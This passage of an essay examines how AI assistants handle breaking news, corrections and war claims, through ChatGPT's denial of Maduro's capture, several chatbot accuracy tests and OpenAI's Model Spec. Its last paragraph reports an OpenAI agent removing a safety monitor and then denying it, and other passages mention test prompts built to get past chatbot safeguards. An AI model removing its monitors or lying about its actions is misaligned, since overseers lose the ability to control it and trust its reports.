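Withdrawal notices may not reach everyone who can see the story. In 2011, Reuters told its professional subscribers that it was withdrawing a mistaken column, but the column stayed online for another couple of hours and ordinary web readers didn't know about the problem, according to The Baron's *Reuters changes kill rule after embarrassing error* (2011). Reuters then decided to put a notice on the article at the same time as it alerted subscribers, and to strike through the wrong part. Under the handbook rules, a withdrawal now deletes the story from Reuters' desktop products, and its online staff ask other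 websites to remove their copies.

The *Washington Post* doesn't grant requests to remove an article "as though it had never been published", and prefers to investigate and correct it. That preserves an honest record of what was published, but it leaves the error where search engines and people training language models can find it. Deleting the page can also mislead an AI assistant, because if copies survive elsewhere, a search may turn up only the error and not the correction. The best result for both people and machines is a page at the same address that explains why the article was withdrawn.

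Corrections should also appear wherever the mistake appeared. Ethics and Journalism's *Best Practices*, from a project at New York University, applies this to social media posts and phone alerts, however old the error is. The *Post* sends a second alert if the first was wrong. Ofcom, the UK regulator, enforces a similar rule for broadcasters. Its *BBC News at Six* found that the BBC broke accuracy rules in February 2021, when a reporter misstated the former Scottish leader Alex Salmond's view on whether his successor should resign. A viewer complained, but the programme never acknowledged the mistake on air.

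Newsrooms often fail to meet these standards. In an article for the Nieman Foundation from around 2009, a researcher wrote that 97% of factual errors reported to 10 daily newspapers went uncorrected. Yet most American editors and reporters believed that a correction "always" followed a detected error. The figure is old, and websites have since made corrections much easier, but an AI company that followed the written rules would do better than many newspapers have.

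### What corrections do for readers

People often keep using a false claim after reading a correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later correction said the closet had been empty. Many readers who remembered the correction still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. The effect shrank when the messages supplied another cause, such as arson.

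When a correction only retracts a claim, readers keep relying on the claim because they have no other explanation to replace it. "19 people died, not 31, because the health office entered some names twice" is therefore a stronger correction than "The toll of 31 was wrong."

Newsrooms disagree about whether a correction should repeat the mistake. Reuters avoids repeating it unless the correction would make no sense otherwise, while the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* include it so that readers can judge how serious it was. Repeating a false claim can make it seem truer, but a reader who remembers a toll of 31 and sees only "this article now gives the correct toll" may not realize that 31 was wrong. The better compromise is to mention the error once, next to the correct figure and an explanation. This works especially well in a conversation because the user has already read the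 wrong answer.

The prominence of a correction also matters. The Online News Association wants an error that first appeared on page 1 to be at least mentioned there. Tom Kearney, an editor interviewed in Burch's *What happens when a mistake is made?*, once ran a large front-page correction because a prominent story had rested on a fundamental misunderstanding.

Brendan Nyhan of Dartmouth College and colleagues found in 2023 that corrections improved people's understanding of a story but lowered their trust in the outlet. Nyhan told Burch that the gain in understanding was larger than the loss of trust, and that newsrooms should correct their errors anyway. A company that cares mainly about its reputation could decide to fix mistakes quietly instead, particularly if its competitors do.

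### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On the morning of 3 January 2026, President Trump announced that US forces had captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife. Hours later, *Wired*'s executive editor, Brian Barrett, asked several AI assistants about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." According to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, it attributed the user's supposed confusion to sensational headlines, misinformation on social media and a mix-up between sanctions and military action. Perplexity answered that no credible reporting supported the question's premise, and that such claims "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios rather than factual events".

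Claude and Google's assistant got the news right. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, told Barrett that these models are "inevitably stuck in the past". *Wired* called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because the training data for the version of ChatGPT it used ended in September 2024. It advised readers to keep that cutoff in mind.

In CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), the Tow Center disagreed that old training data was the real limit. It put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that ChatGPT was inconsistent about when to search. Because OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT decides when a question needs a search, the Tow Center called ChatGPT's failure to search on a plain question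 about current events "a product defect".

The correct answer in the 5 January retest may reflect a fix by OpenAI rather than erratic searching by ChatGPT. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after hearing from Barrett and found that OpenAI had "apparently already patched" the problem. But he was guessing from a few brief tests, and chance or a slightly different question could have produced the same change. Either way, the answer improved while the model's training data stayed the same. This supports the Tow Center's main point, as do the correct answers that two rival assistants, whose models also have cutoffs, gave on the first day.

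The Tow Center is right about the product people were using, though *Wired* is right about a language model working alone. Users can't see whether an assistant will search, so a warning that it might be out of date leaves them to guess. Searching every time would cost companies money and slow answers down. But an unnecessary search wastes only a few seconds, and skipping a necessary one is much worse because it can lead an assistant to tell someone that a real military raid is a hoax.

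A Perplexity spokesperson told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which the Tow Center took to mean that the system had put less computing power into the answer. A question about the sudden capture of a president does look odd, and if such filters treat odd questions as suspicious, the system will put the least computing power into questions about the most surprising news, where an old model most needs help.

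A lot of misinformation spread that day about a real event. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* found that viral pictures of Maduro under guard were fake, partly by detecting a watermark from Google's AI tools. The fact-check also states that the White House had confirmed the operation. An assistant that retrieved only the headline could easily mistake it for evidence that the capture never happened.

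Assistants can also be out of date about events that are no longer breaking news. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* reports that chatbots in the EBU and BBC's tests had trouble keeping up with the latest European leaders and the new pope. A model with high confidence in an outdated answer may not search for a current one, so these errors can occur even without a fraud filter or a shortage of early coverage.

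### What missing records show

ChatGPT treated the lack of any record of a raid as evidence that no raid had happened. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the records would have included a raid if one had happened. The odds calculation for second sources also applies here, with a missing record in place of a report.

Suppose an assistant initially gives an event a 50% chance of having happened. A model's training data would contain 98% of events this large from before its cutoff and none from after it. If the event didn't happen, the data certainly contains no record of it. Finding no record should then change the estimate as follows:

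| When the event would have happened | Chance of no record if it happened | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 2% | 2% |
| Equally likely before or after | 51% | 34% |
| After the cutoff | 100% | 50% |

In the last row, the missing record has no value as evidence. Thousands of old articles that call Maduro the president don't help either, because they would exist whether or not US forces captured him in 2026. Perplexity's answer said he was president "as of late 2025", and the Tow Center generously calls the answer "technically accurate" for that reason. But the answer also denied, without giving a date, that any invasion had taken place.

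Presidents are rarely captured, so an assistant that always denies a capture will be right on almost every day, but it can still be wrong for most of the people who ask, because far more people ask when a capture has happened. Suppose that on an ordinary day ten people ask whether Maduro has been captured, that a million ask on the day it happens, and that it happens on one day in 10,000. The 9,999 ordinary days produce about 100,000 questions in total, so the assistant gives the wrong answer to about ten in eleven of the people who ask.

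A viral hoax would produce a rush of questions just as a real event would, so being asked about an event doesn't establish that it happened, but it is a good reason to search. Finding nothing is evidence against the event, and how strong it is depends on the time and place. Ten minutes after a raid, there may be no reports yet. Six hours after a raid that the US president is said to have announced, finding no reports would be nearly conclusive evidence that the claim is false. For a strike on a small town with no phone signal, a lack of reports might mean little even after a day.

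An assistant that can't search should give the date its information ends: "My information stops in September 2024, so I can't tell whether this has happened since." If ChatGPT had written that, its failure to search would only have inconvenienced the user. Instead, it told the user that they had fallen for misinformation, and someone who believed it might have stopped trusting the newspapers that had reported the story correctly.

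### Why assistants' mistakes stay uncorrected

Readers can find errors in a newspaper because they all see the same page, but corrections can still be slow. On 2 October 2019, Glenn Kessler, the *Washington Post*'s fact-checker, pointed out that a front-page *New York Times* story had put a visit by Joe Biden to Kyiv in the wrong month. The *Times* corrected the date more than six weeks later, within hours of a series of Kessler's posts going viral. It said nobody there had known of his earlier complaint. A wrong answer in a private chat with an AI system usually has only one reader, who is badly placed to notice the mistake because they asked about something they didn't know.

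By the time anyone notices an error in an AI system's answer, the user may have closed the chat and passed the answer on. If the company keeps conversations, it could look for other people who got the same answer, but the wording will vary, some users will have deleted their chats, and many would object to the company searching through the rest. A newspaper doesn't have to track down each reader, because it can attach a correction to the article.

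In December 2024, Apple's AI feature for summarising iPhone notifications condensed several BBC News alerts and wrongly told users that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The BBC complained, because it had reported no such thing and the summary appeared under its name. In January 2025, Apple publicly suspended the summaries for news apps. This prevented further errors but didn't correct the false summary for people who had already read it. The BBC had no good way to reach them either. It could have sent a correcting alert, as the *Post*'s policy recommends, but Apple's software might have summarised that too.

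Search companies have made less visible changes. Bing's AI summaries failed on some queries in NPR's July 2026 test on foreign propaganda. After NPR gave Microsoft those queries, Bing stopped showing summaries for them. Google told NPR that it had already updated some of its responses. DuckDuckGo said it asks users to flag bad answers and fixes them "continuously". In the statements NPR reported, none of the three companies mentioned notifying people who had seen the earlier answers.

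Removing a bad summary is better than leaving it up, and users still get the ordinary search results. But removing it is closer to the quiet overwriting that Reuters forbids than to a correction. Someone who returns to Bing to check what they read will find no sign that it was wrong. Fixing individual queries also makes the problem harder to measure, because a researcher who repeats NPR's questions may no longer see errors even if Bing still fails on similar ones. Marcus accuses AI companies in general of relying on undisclosed patches like these, though he doesn't know how many people work on them.

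A public list of errors would help with this even if companies couldn't notify anyone. NewsGuard bases 12.5% of a news site's reliability score on its corrections, and a site must publish some, not just have a written policy, to earn those points. An AI company could likewise publish each false claim, the dates its assistant repeated it, the right answer and the cause of the error, without revealing anyone's conversation. An entry for 3 January 2026 might explain that ChatGPT had denied Maduro's capture because it didn't search. Researchers could then check whether the company had fixed the cause or only that one answer.

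An assistant can correct itself most easily while the user is still in the conversation. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually produces a better answer. But the second answer may contradict the first, and a user who sees only a new death toll won't know whether the official figure changed or the assistant had misread it. If the health office has revised its figure, the assistant can write: "The toll has changed since I answered. The health office now says 27." If the assistant made the mistake, it should say so: "I told you that the air force had killed 31 people. That was wrong. The health office's figure of 31 covered all the deaths, and I had no evidence of who was responsible."

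## What tests of AI assistants on news and war claims have found

ChatGPT's denial that US forces had captured Nicolás Maduro was a serious mistake, but one answer can't show how often assistants make such mistakes. Since 2025, broadcasters, fact-checkers, academics and companies have tried to measure this. The failure rates they report range from 5% to 90%, mainly because they asked different kinds of questions and defined failure differently.

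### Questions about ordinary news

The BBC and the EBU, an association of public broadcasters, ran the broadest test. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. The questions came from audiences and included "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" Journalists graded each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it added a slant that its source didn't have. For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues.

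The broadcasters asked 3,113 questions, including extra ones about local news, but the main percentages cover only the 2,709 graded answers to the shared questions. Of these answers, 45% had at least one significant issue and another 36% had only lesser ones. Significant sourcing problems affected 31% of answers, major inaccuracies 20%, and missing context 14%.

Gemini raised these averages. Journalists found a significant issue in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. Without Gemini, the overall rate would be about 34% instead of 45%, and the rate for sourcing issues would be about 18% instead of 31%.

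The broadcasters also began each question with a request such as "Use DW sources where possible". Few ordinary users would add this, and it gave the assistants another way to make mistakes. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini treated a satirical radio segment as a news source and linked to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the information in its answer.

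Results also varied widely between questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Assistants did worst on fast-moving stories, complicated timelines and subjects where it matters who is making a claim. Questions about wars often have all three features, so assistants probably fail on them more often than average.

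Broadcasters have an interest in these results, because assistants use their journalism and may draw away their readers. But the BBC also reported an improvement, with the share of answers that had a significant issue falling from 51% in its own earlier test to 37% in its second round. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no second international round seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

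Assistants did much better in a February 2026 test reported in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC News reports in six languages, then put each question to six chatbots with web search. The chatbots answered 88% of the questions correctly on average. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 95.6%, and GPT-5 scored 85%.

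Real users don't supply five possible answers, and when the researchers removed the options from one day's questions, accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%. More than 70% of the errors in the main test came from searches that found nothing relevant, or found a page on the same subject with different details. For example, BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. One chatbot found an English-language industry site that put the figure at 10–12%, and answered 10%. The test counted this as wrong because the chatbot hadn't found the BBC's figure, but the result doesn't show which figure is right.

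Suzgun and colleagues then changed one detail in some of the questions to make the premise false. The accuracy of four leading models fell from 88–96% to between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4). According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, Gemini 3 Pro pointed out 80% of the false premises but gave the right final answer only 55% of the time. Grok pointed out only 59%, but its searches often found the correct facts anyway.

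The highest failure rate comes from a May 2026 study by Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models. *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, a Bloomberg story in The Star, describes the study, in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Forum AI said that 90% of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Only 36% contained a factual error, so more than half of the election answers apparently failed for bias or sourcing alone. Bias and sourcing are much harder to judge than factual errors, and Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, built with advice from experts. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said it would welcome the chance to review the underlying data.

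### Falsehoods that fact-checkers had already exposed

NewsGuard runs a narrower test of whether chatbots repeat particular claims it has found to be false. Each edition of its monitor uses ten such claims. Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) explains that NewsGuard asks about each claim in three ways. One question is neutral, one assumes the claim is true, and one tries to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

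In NewsGuard's *One-Year AI Audit Progress Report* (2025), the company announced that the share of answers repeating a false claim had almost doubled in a year, from 18% to 35%. Over the same period, refusals fell from 31% to zero, according to The Decoder. The remaining answers debunked the claim:

| Result | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
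| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |

Users had therefore become more likely to get a falsehood and also more likely to get a correction. NewsGuard said in its release that the "average fail rate" had doubled, but its monthly reports count refusals as failures too. By that definition, the rate fell from 49% to 35%. Among the questions chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%, which is much less than a doubling. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the figures to AI companies making their chatbots decline fewer questions and giving them access to the web.

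The results also depend heavily on which ten claims NewsGuard chooses. The chatbots' failure rate, including refusals, was 40% in June 2025, 25% in July and 35% in August. The chatbots can't have changed that much in three months. NewsGuard attributed the June figure to a surge of breaking news, including the start of the war between Israel and Iran (*AI False Claim Monitor*, 2025).

Scores for individual chatbots are even less reliable, because each is based on only 30 answers (ten claims, each asked in three ways). Euronews (2025) reported that in August 2025, false claims appeared in 10% of Claude's answers (three of 30), 17% of Gemini's, 40% of ChatGPT's and 57% of those from Inflection's Pi.

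NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the average at just over 28% in January 2026. After such large monthly swings, a fall from 35% to 28% is weak evidence of improvement. NewsGuard repeated the audit in May with ten claims and the same 11 chatbots, but readers have to give the company their details to download the results.

Some academics think NewsGuard's methods exaggerate how often chatbots repeat false claims. In March 2025, the company reported that chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study, criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for choosing obscure ones designed to evade safety filters, and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. In their own test on 22 April 2025, the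 researchers put 13 prompts, five of them NewsGuard's, to four chatbots several times from Britain and Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5%, supported the false claim.

That figure is low partly because the marking was lenient. Thirty answers cited a Pravda site without supporting its claim, and about a third of those presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports". This false balance was not counted as supporting disinformation. Stricter marking would have produced a rate above 5%, though probably still well below 33%.

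### The NPR test of July 2026

NPR worked with NewsGuard to test chatbots, compared them with ordinary search engines, and published its marking rules. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and its fact-checks of them. The two organisations wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For instance, after Russia shelled a historic monastery in Kyiv and Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine, the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, and every chatbot pointed out that the premise was wrong.

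In mid-July, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR then asked three things about each answer:

- Did it begin with an accurate yes or no, or by challenging the false premise?
- Did it accurately analyse the premise or the sources anywhere?
- Did it reach the right conclusion?

An answer counted as a debunk if it got three yeses, a complete failure if it got three noes, and "muddled" otherwise. Chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

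For the comparison with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. It took the first page of results for each question from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, and counted a page as a failure if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports that chatbots failed on 12 of 180 answers (7%) and search engines on 18 of 120 pages (15%). *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, the source of these figures, is a trade article that AI drafted and Abu-Fadel edited.

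Both standards are lenient. A search page could pass with nine false links and one good one, and a user might open only the false ones. A chatbot answer could avoid being counted as a complete failure even if it began by affirming the story. Meta AI's answer about Ukrainian soldiers in France, whose caveats came late, seems to be an example. The result is good evidence that chatbots are no worse than a page of links for questions like these. But the 300 results came from only 15 stories, so a few different stories could have changed the gap considerably.

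Search engines' AI summaries did worse than both. They debunked most of the stories, but failed completely more often than the links below them. The three search engines differed a lot. Google displayed a summary for all but three questions, and most of its summaries were right. Bing displayed one for fewer than half, and most of those failed. DuckDuckGo was in between.

A Google spokesperson objected to the method, saying that many of the "failed" responses "provided useful context and links", and that the questions were "rare" and did not represent normal use. The objection about useful context applies mostly to muddled answers, which NPR left out of its comparison with search. NPR found that search summaries seldom gave such answers. The objection about rare questions is fair, because the test can't show how often an ordinary Google user sees propaganda, but it does show what answers people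 get when they check a false story they have heard.

### Asking before the fact-check appears

Chatbots in NPR's test could often find a published debunking. Full Fact tried to remove that advantage. From February 2026, it asked ChatGPT, Grok and several versions of Gemini a neutral question about each claim just before publishing its own article about it, then asked again afterwards.

In five months Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. It often grouped several models' mistakes about one claim into a single entry, so the number of wrong answers was higher. It didn't report how many questions it had asked, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. Most errors concerned pictures and videos. ChatGPT, for example, mistook a scene from an Egyptian television series for real footage of an Israeli soldier caught in an artillery blast.

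Models often gave better answers after a fact check was published. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real changed its answer after Full Fact's article appeared. Other corrections went less well. Grok withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly said he wasn't the mayor.

OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact used their developer channels instead of the products most people use. OpenAI added that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures themselves, which makes a picture much harder to check. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that when it retested the claims on Gemini's website, the answers "consistently debunked" them. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact contacted it about the results, when the fact-checks were already online, so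 the retest can't show what Gemini's website would have told users before the fact-checks appeared.

Full Fact has since started a broader benchmark, described in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026. Its staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and analysed the answers to 22 questions, including some on voter identification and support for asylum seekers. None of the models repeated the main falsehoods about the sensitive subjects. Their more common problems were giving outdated figures and presenting rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it.

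### State media among the citations

Several organisations have counted how often chatbots cite state media, regardless of what the answers say. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) is an October 2025 study for ISD, a research group that tracks extremism and disinformation. It tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek with 15 questions about the war in Ukraine, each asked in five languages. Of the 300 answers, 18% cited a source that ISD attributed to the Russian state.

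The wording of the question made a large difference. The rate was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for biased ones such as "Why is Ukraine refusing to end the war?", and 24% for "malicious" ones that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. The language in which the question was asked mattered much less.

FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reported a far higher figure. In October and November 2025, it put about 180 questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on the conflicts between Israel and Hamas, Russia and Ukraine, and China and Taiwan, and found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of responses. But FDD counted outlets from any country as "state-aligned" if they follow a government's agenda and lack editorial independence. One of the most cited was Al Jazeera, which Qatar funds. Suzgun and colleagues found that Al Jazeera's English site and Turkey's Anadolu Agency, which FDD also counted,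 were among the ten sites that chatbots cited most for everyday news, so including them was bound to raise the rate. The 57% figure is of little use to readers who value Al Jazeera's reporting from Gaza.

FDD also ended every question with "Cite your sources", and more citations mean more chances to include a state outlet. If each link had a 10% chance of leading to a state outlet, an answer with four links would have a 34% chance of counting against the chatbot.

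A citation doesn't show that the assistant believed the source, either. Linking to the government's news agency for the air force's denial in Telmar properly attributes the denial. The same link would be a serious problem if the assistant used it to support the statement that no aircraft flew. ISD found a case closer to the second kind. ChatGPT cited an Azerbaijani site's repost of an article from the Russian state outlet RT, and listed it beside verified sources on alleged Ukrainian war crimes. A user would have had trouble recognising it as Russian state media.

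More recent studies have found similar citations. Forum AI found state-controlled sources in 35% of answers about foreign policy, including 51% of ChatGPT's and 44% of Grok's. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reports that the think tank Demos tested chatbots with 50 propaganda narratives from an outlet under EU sanctions. Unlike these studies, NPR compared AI answers with search engines, and found that the answers mostly cited state media about as often as search engines linked to it. It also found that Claude's failed answers cited state media more often than its successful ones, which suggests that these sources may do some harm.

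### Why the figures differ

Put side by side, the main results look contradictory:

| Test | When | What counted against an answer | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | April 2025 | It supported a false claim | 5% |
| EBU | May–June 2025 | It had any significant issue | 45% |
| NewsGuard | August 2025 | It repeated a false claim | 35% |
| Maristany de las Casas | October 2025 | It cited a Russian state source | 18% |
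| FDD | October–November 2025 | It cited state-aligned media | 57% |
| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | It chose the wrong option | 12% |
| Forum AI, in The Star | May 2026 | It failed on accuracy, bias or sources (elections only) | 90% |
| NPR | July 2026 | It was not a full debunk | About 25% |
| NPR | July 2026 | It did not challenge the falsehood at all | 7% |

Applying several of these tests to the same answer resolves most of the contradiction. Suppose a user asks, "Why did the rebels bomb the market?" three weeks after the explosion in Telmar, when the evidence points to the air force. The assistant replies, "Several reports say the rebels bombed the market to punish traders. Some of these reports come from the government's news agency, and other sources blame the air force."

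An EBU journalist would probably find a significant issue with the answer because it leaves out the bomb fragments and flight records. NPR would call it muddled because it accepts the premise at first, then says something accurate about the sources, but never reaches the right conclusion. The answer would therefore count toward NPR's 25% but not its 7%. The academics who found a rate of 5% might pass it because it doesn't clearly confirm the claim. A count of state-media citations would include the answer if it linked to the government's agency, whatever else it said.

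The tests also differ in how they treat refusals. NewsGuard counts them as failures, which is mainly why Chinese chatbots did so badly in its August 2026 audit. The EBU left refusals out of its grading, and ISD praised Gemini for declining some of the malicious questions. All three choices are defensible, but a company could improve its result in one test and worsen it in another by changing how often its assistant declines.

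Test results depend as much on the questions asked as on how the answers are marked. NewsGuard and NPR asked about stories invented to deceive people, and some of their questions assumed the stories were true. A 25% failure rate on those questions doesn't mean that a quarter of all answers about news are wrong. The EBU's questions were closer to what people usually ask, but its journalists looked for many more kinds of fault.

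NewsGuard sells reliability ratings for news sites, so it benefits if its tests convince AI companies that their products need help telling good sources from bad. It supplied the false stories and fact-checks for NPR's test as well as its own, so both tests depend on its judgment. However, NPR reports that the researcher Morgan Wack audited some of the same models with similar claims and found a similar range of failure rates.

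AI companies have released newer models since each of these tests, and current products may do better, so none of the figures should be treated as a current score for ChatGPT, Gemini or any other assistant. The figures also show no clear trend. The chatbots NPR tested debunked about three-quarters of false claims in July 2026, but NewsGuard had already reported a debunk rate of 75% in July 2025, using different claims and harder prompts.

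### Claims that were still open

Hardly any of these tests measure how assistants handle a claim that nobody has settled. Testers need to know the right answer to mark a response, so they choose claims that someone has already checked. Full Fact came closest by asking assistants about a claim before publishing its fact check, but it had already reached its own conclusion, and others may have debunked the claim earlier.

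The limited evidence suggests that assistants do worse on false claims before anyone has published a fact-check. Abu-Fadel reports that in research by Wack and others, models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of those that none had. June 2025, the worst month of that summer in NewsGuard's tests, fits this pattern. In its report on that month, NewsGuard (2025) wrote that reliable information was "often scarce or delayed compared with false claims".

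Even these results come only from claims that turned out to be false. A chatbot that answered "That didn't happen" to every question would have debunked all 15 stories in NPR's test and all ten in any edition of NewsGuard's monitor. ChatGPT's answer about Maduro's capture would have looked like an excellent debunk if the capture had been a hoax. To tell careful assistants from dismissive ones, testers would need to mix false stories with surprising true ones that are just as new.

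Suzgun and colleagues asked chatbots about true events within about a day, but they treated the BBC's report as the correct answer. One question asked how many detainees linked to Islamic State had been moved from Syria to Iraq, a number that came from a spokesperson. A chatbot was marked correct if it picked that number, but the score doesn't show whether it would have told an ordinary user that the number was the spokesperson's claim.

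Testers could mark answers about open claims without knowing the truth. On Tuesday evening in Telmar, nobody can say whether 31 is the right death toll, but a journalist can already check whether an assistant attributes the number to the health office and mentions that no independent count exists. The EBU's headings for sourcing, context and separating opinion from fact would suit this well. Testers could also save the answers and review them three weeks later, when the burial records came out. By then, "31 people died" would look wrong, although it had looked correct on Tuesday, while "The health office says 31 people died, but nobody has confirmed it" would still be a good answer for what was known on Tuesday.

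## Turning newsroom standards into rules for AI systems

Training or testing an assistant on unresolved claims requires a written standard for what a good answer contains. AI companies have published some relevant rules, and public broadcasters have published their own list, but both leave out things that careful newsrooms do.

### OpenAI's rules in October 2025

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, gives each rule a level of authority (OpenAI, 2025). "Root" rules hold whatever anyone asks. User-level rules, such as "Do not lie" and "Assume an objective point of view", hold unless a user or a developer (a company building its own product on the model) explicitly asks for something else. Guidelines are the weakest because hints in the conversation can override them.

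The honesty rule covers omissions as well as false statements. The model must not mislead people by "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding". Hiding the air force's denial in Telmar would break this rule. When a model turns "the health office said 31 people died" into "31 people died", it has usually just summarised badly. The user is still misled, but a rule about deliberate deception doesn't clearly cover this.

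OpenAI's Model Spec says that on factual questions, the model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. OpenAI quoted this line to NPR in August 2026 when asked about foreign propaganda. The rule works for the Spec's own example, whether the Earth is flat, but there is no scientific literature on a strike that happened last night. Where there are several perspectives, the Spec says the model should give them attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". But in its first week, the story about secret Chinese cargo flights to Iran was widely accepted with almost no evidence. In a dispute about facts, the model should weigh perspectives by the evidence alone.

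Under OpenAI's separate rule against flattery, the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question. This rule can be tested more directly than the company's other rules for news, and the paired questions in NPR's test already come close to testing it.

OpenAI's rule on uncertainty is only a guideline. The company wants the model to mention uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does, and to do so more clearly when a mistake could do serious harm. The model should use ordinary words instead of percentages unless someone asks for numbers. The guideline ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

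Some details would worry a news editor. OpenAI lets the model put a qualifier near the doubtful part "or at the end of the response", which would excuse much of what Meta AI did when it left its doubts about the Ukrainian soldiers story until late in the answer. For uncertain numbers, OpenAI recommends either ranges or words such as "about" and "around". Readers barely noticed such words in the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, and a model can't get a range from a single ministry's toll.

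Developers can override the objectivity rule too. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model does so without telling the user about the instruction. With a similar instruction, a government could build a news chatbot that argues its side of a war. OpenAI's usage policies forbid some forms of intentional deception, but enforcing them means catching the developer afterwards. People who use ChatGPT itself have better protection. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) repeats OpenAI's commitment never to use its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity.

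### The revision of October 2026

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

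The rules that matter for news seem to have changed less than the headings. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency now mean being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Objectivity is still one of the stronger defaults. A user can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume the user wants one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. The 2025 version already required an explicit request. Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the two versions and calls them "philosophically and practically similar".

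His main complaint is that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. That would be a serious weakness in a rule about contested claims. An example in which an assistant denies that the Earth is flat would teach it little, because nearly everyone agrees that it should. A more useful example would be a strike with one accuser, one denial and a video that nobody has dated.

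An update between the two versions may matter more for news than the reorganisation. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that on 18 August 2026 the company clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises" and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Newsrooms also distinguish false claims from unverified ones. ChatGPT failed to make this distinction in January, when it denied that Nicolás Maduro had been captured.

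The October version also has a new section on using past conversations and stored memories to work out what people want. In news answers, an assistant that remembers its user supports a rebel group might soften its account of an attack by that group. Memory can reasonably change an answer's language, length, and amount of background, but it shouldn't change who the assistant says carried out the attack. The objectivity default rules out such a change, if the model follows it.

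Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" its Model Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Under the 2025 version of the Spec, models were already supposed to be forthright about their actions.

### What other companies and broadcasters ask for

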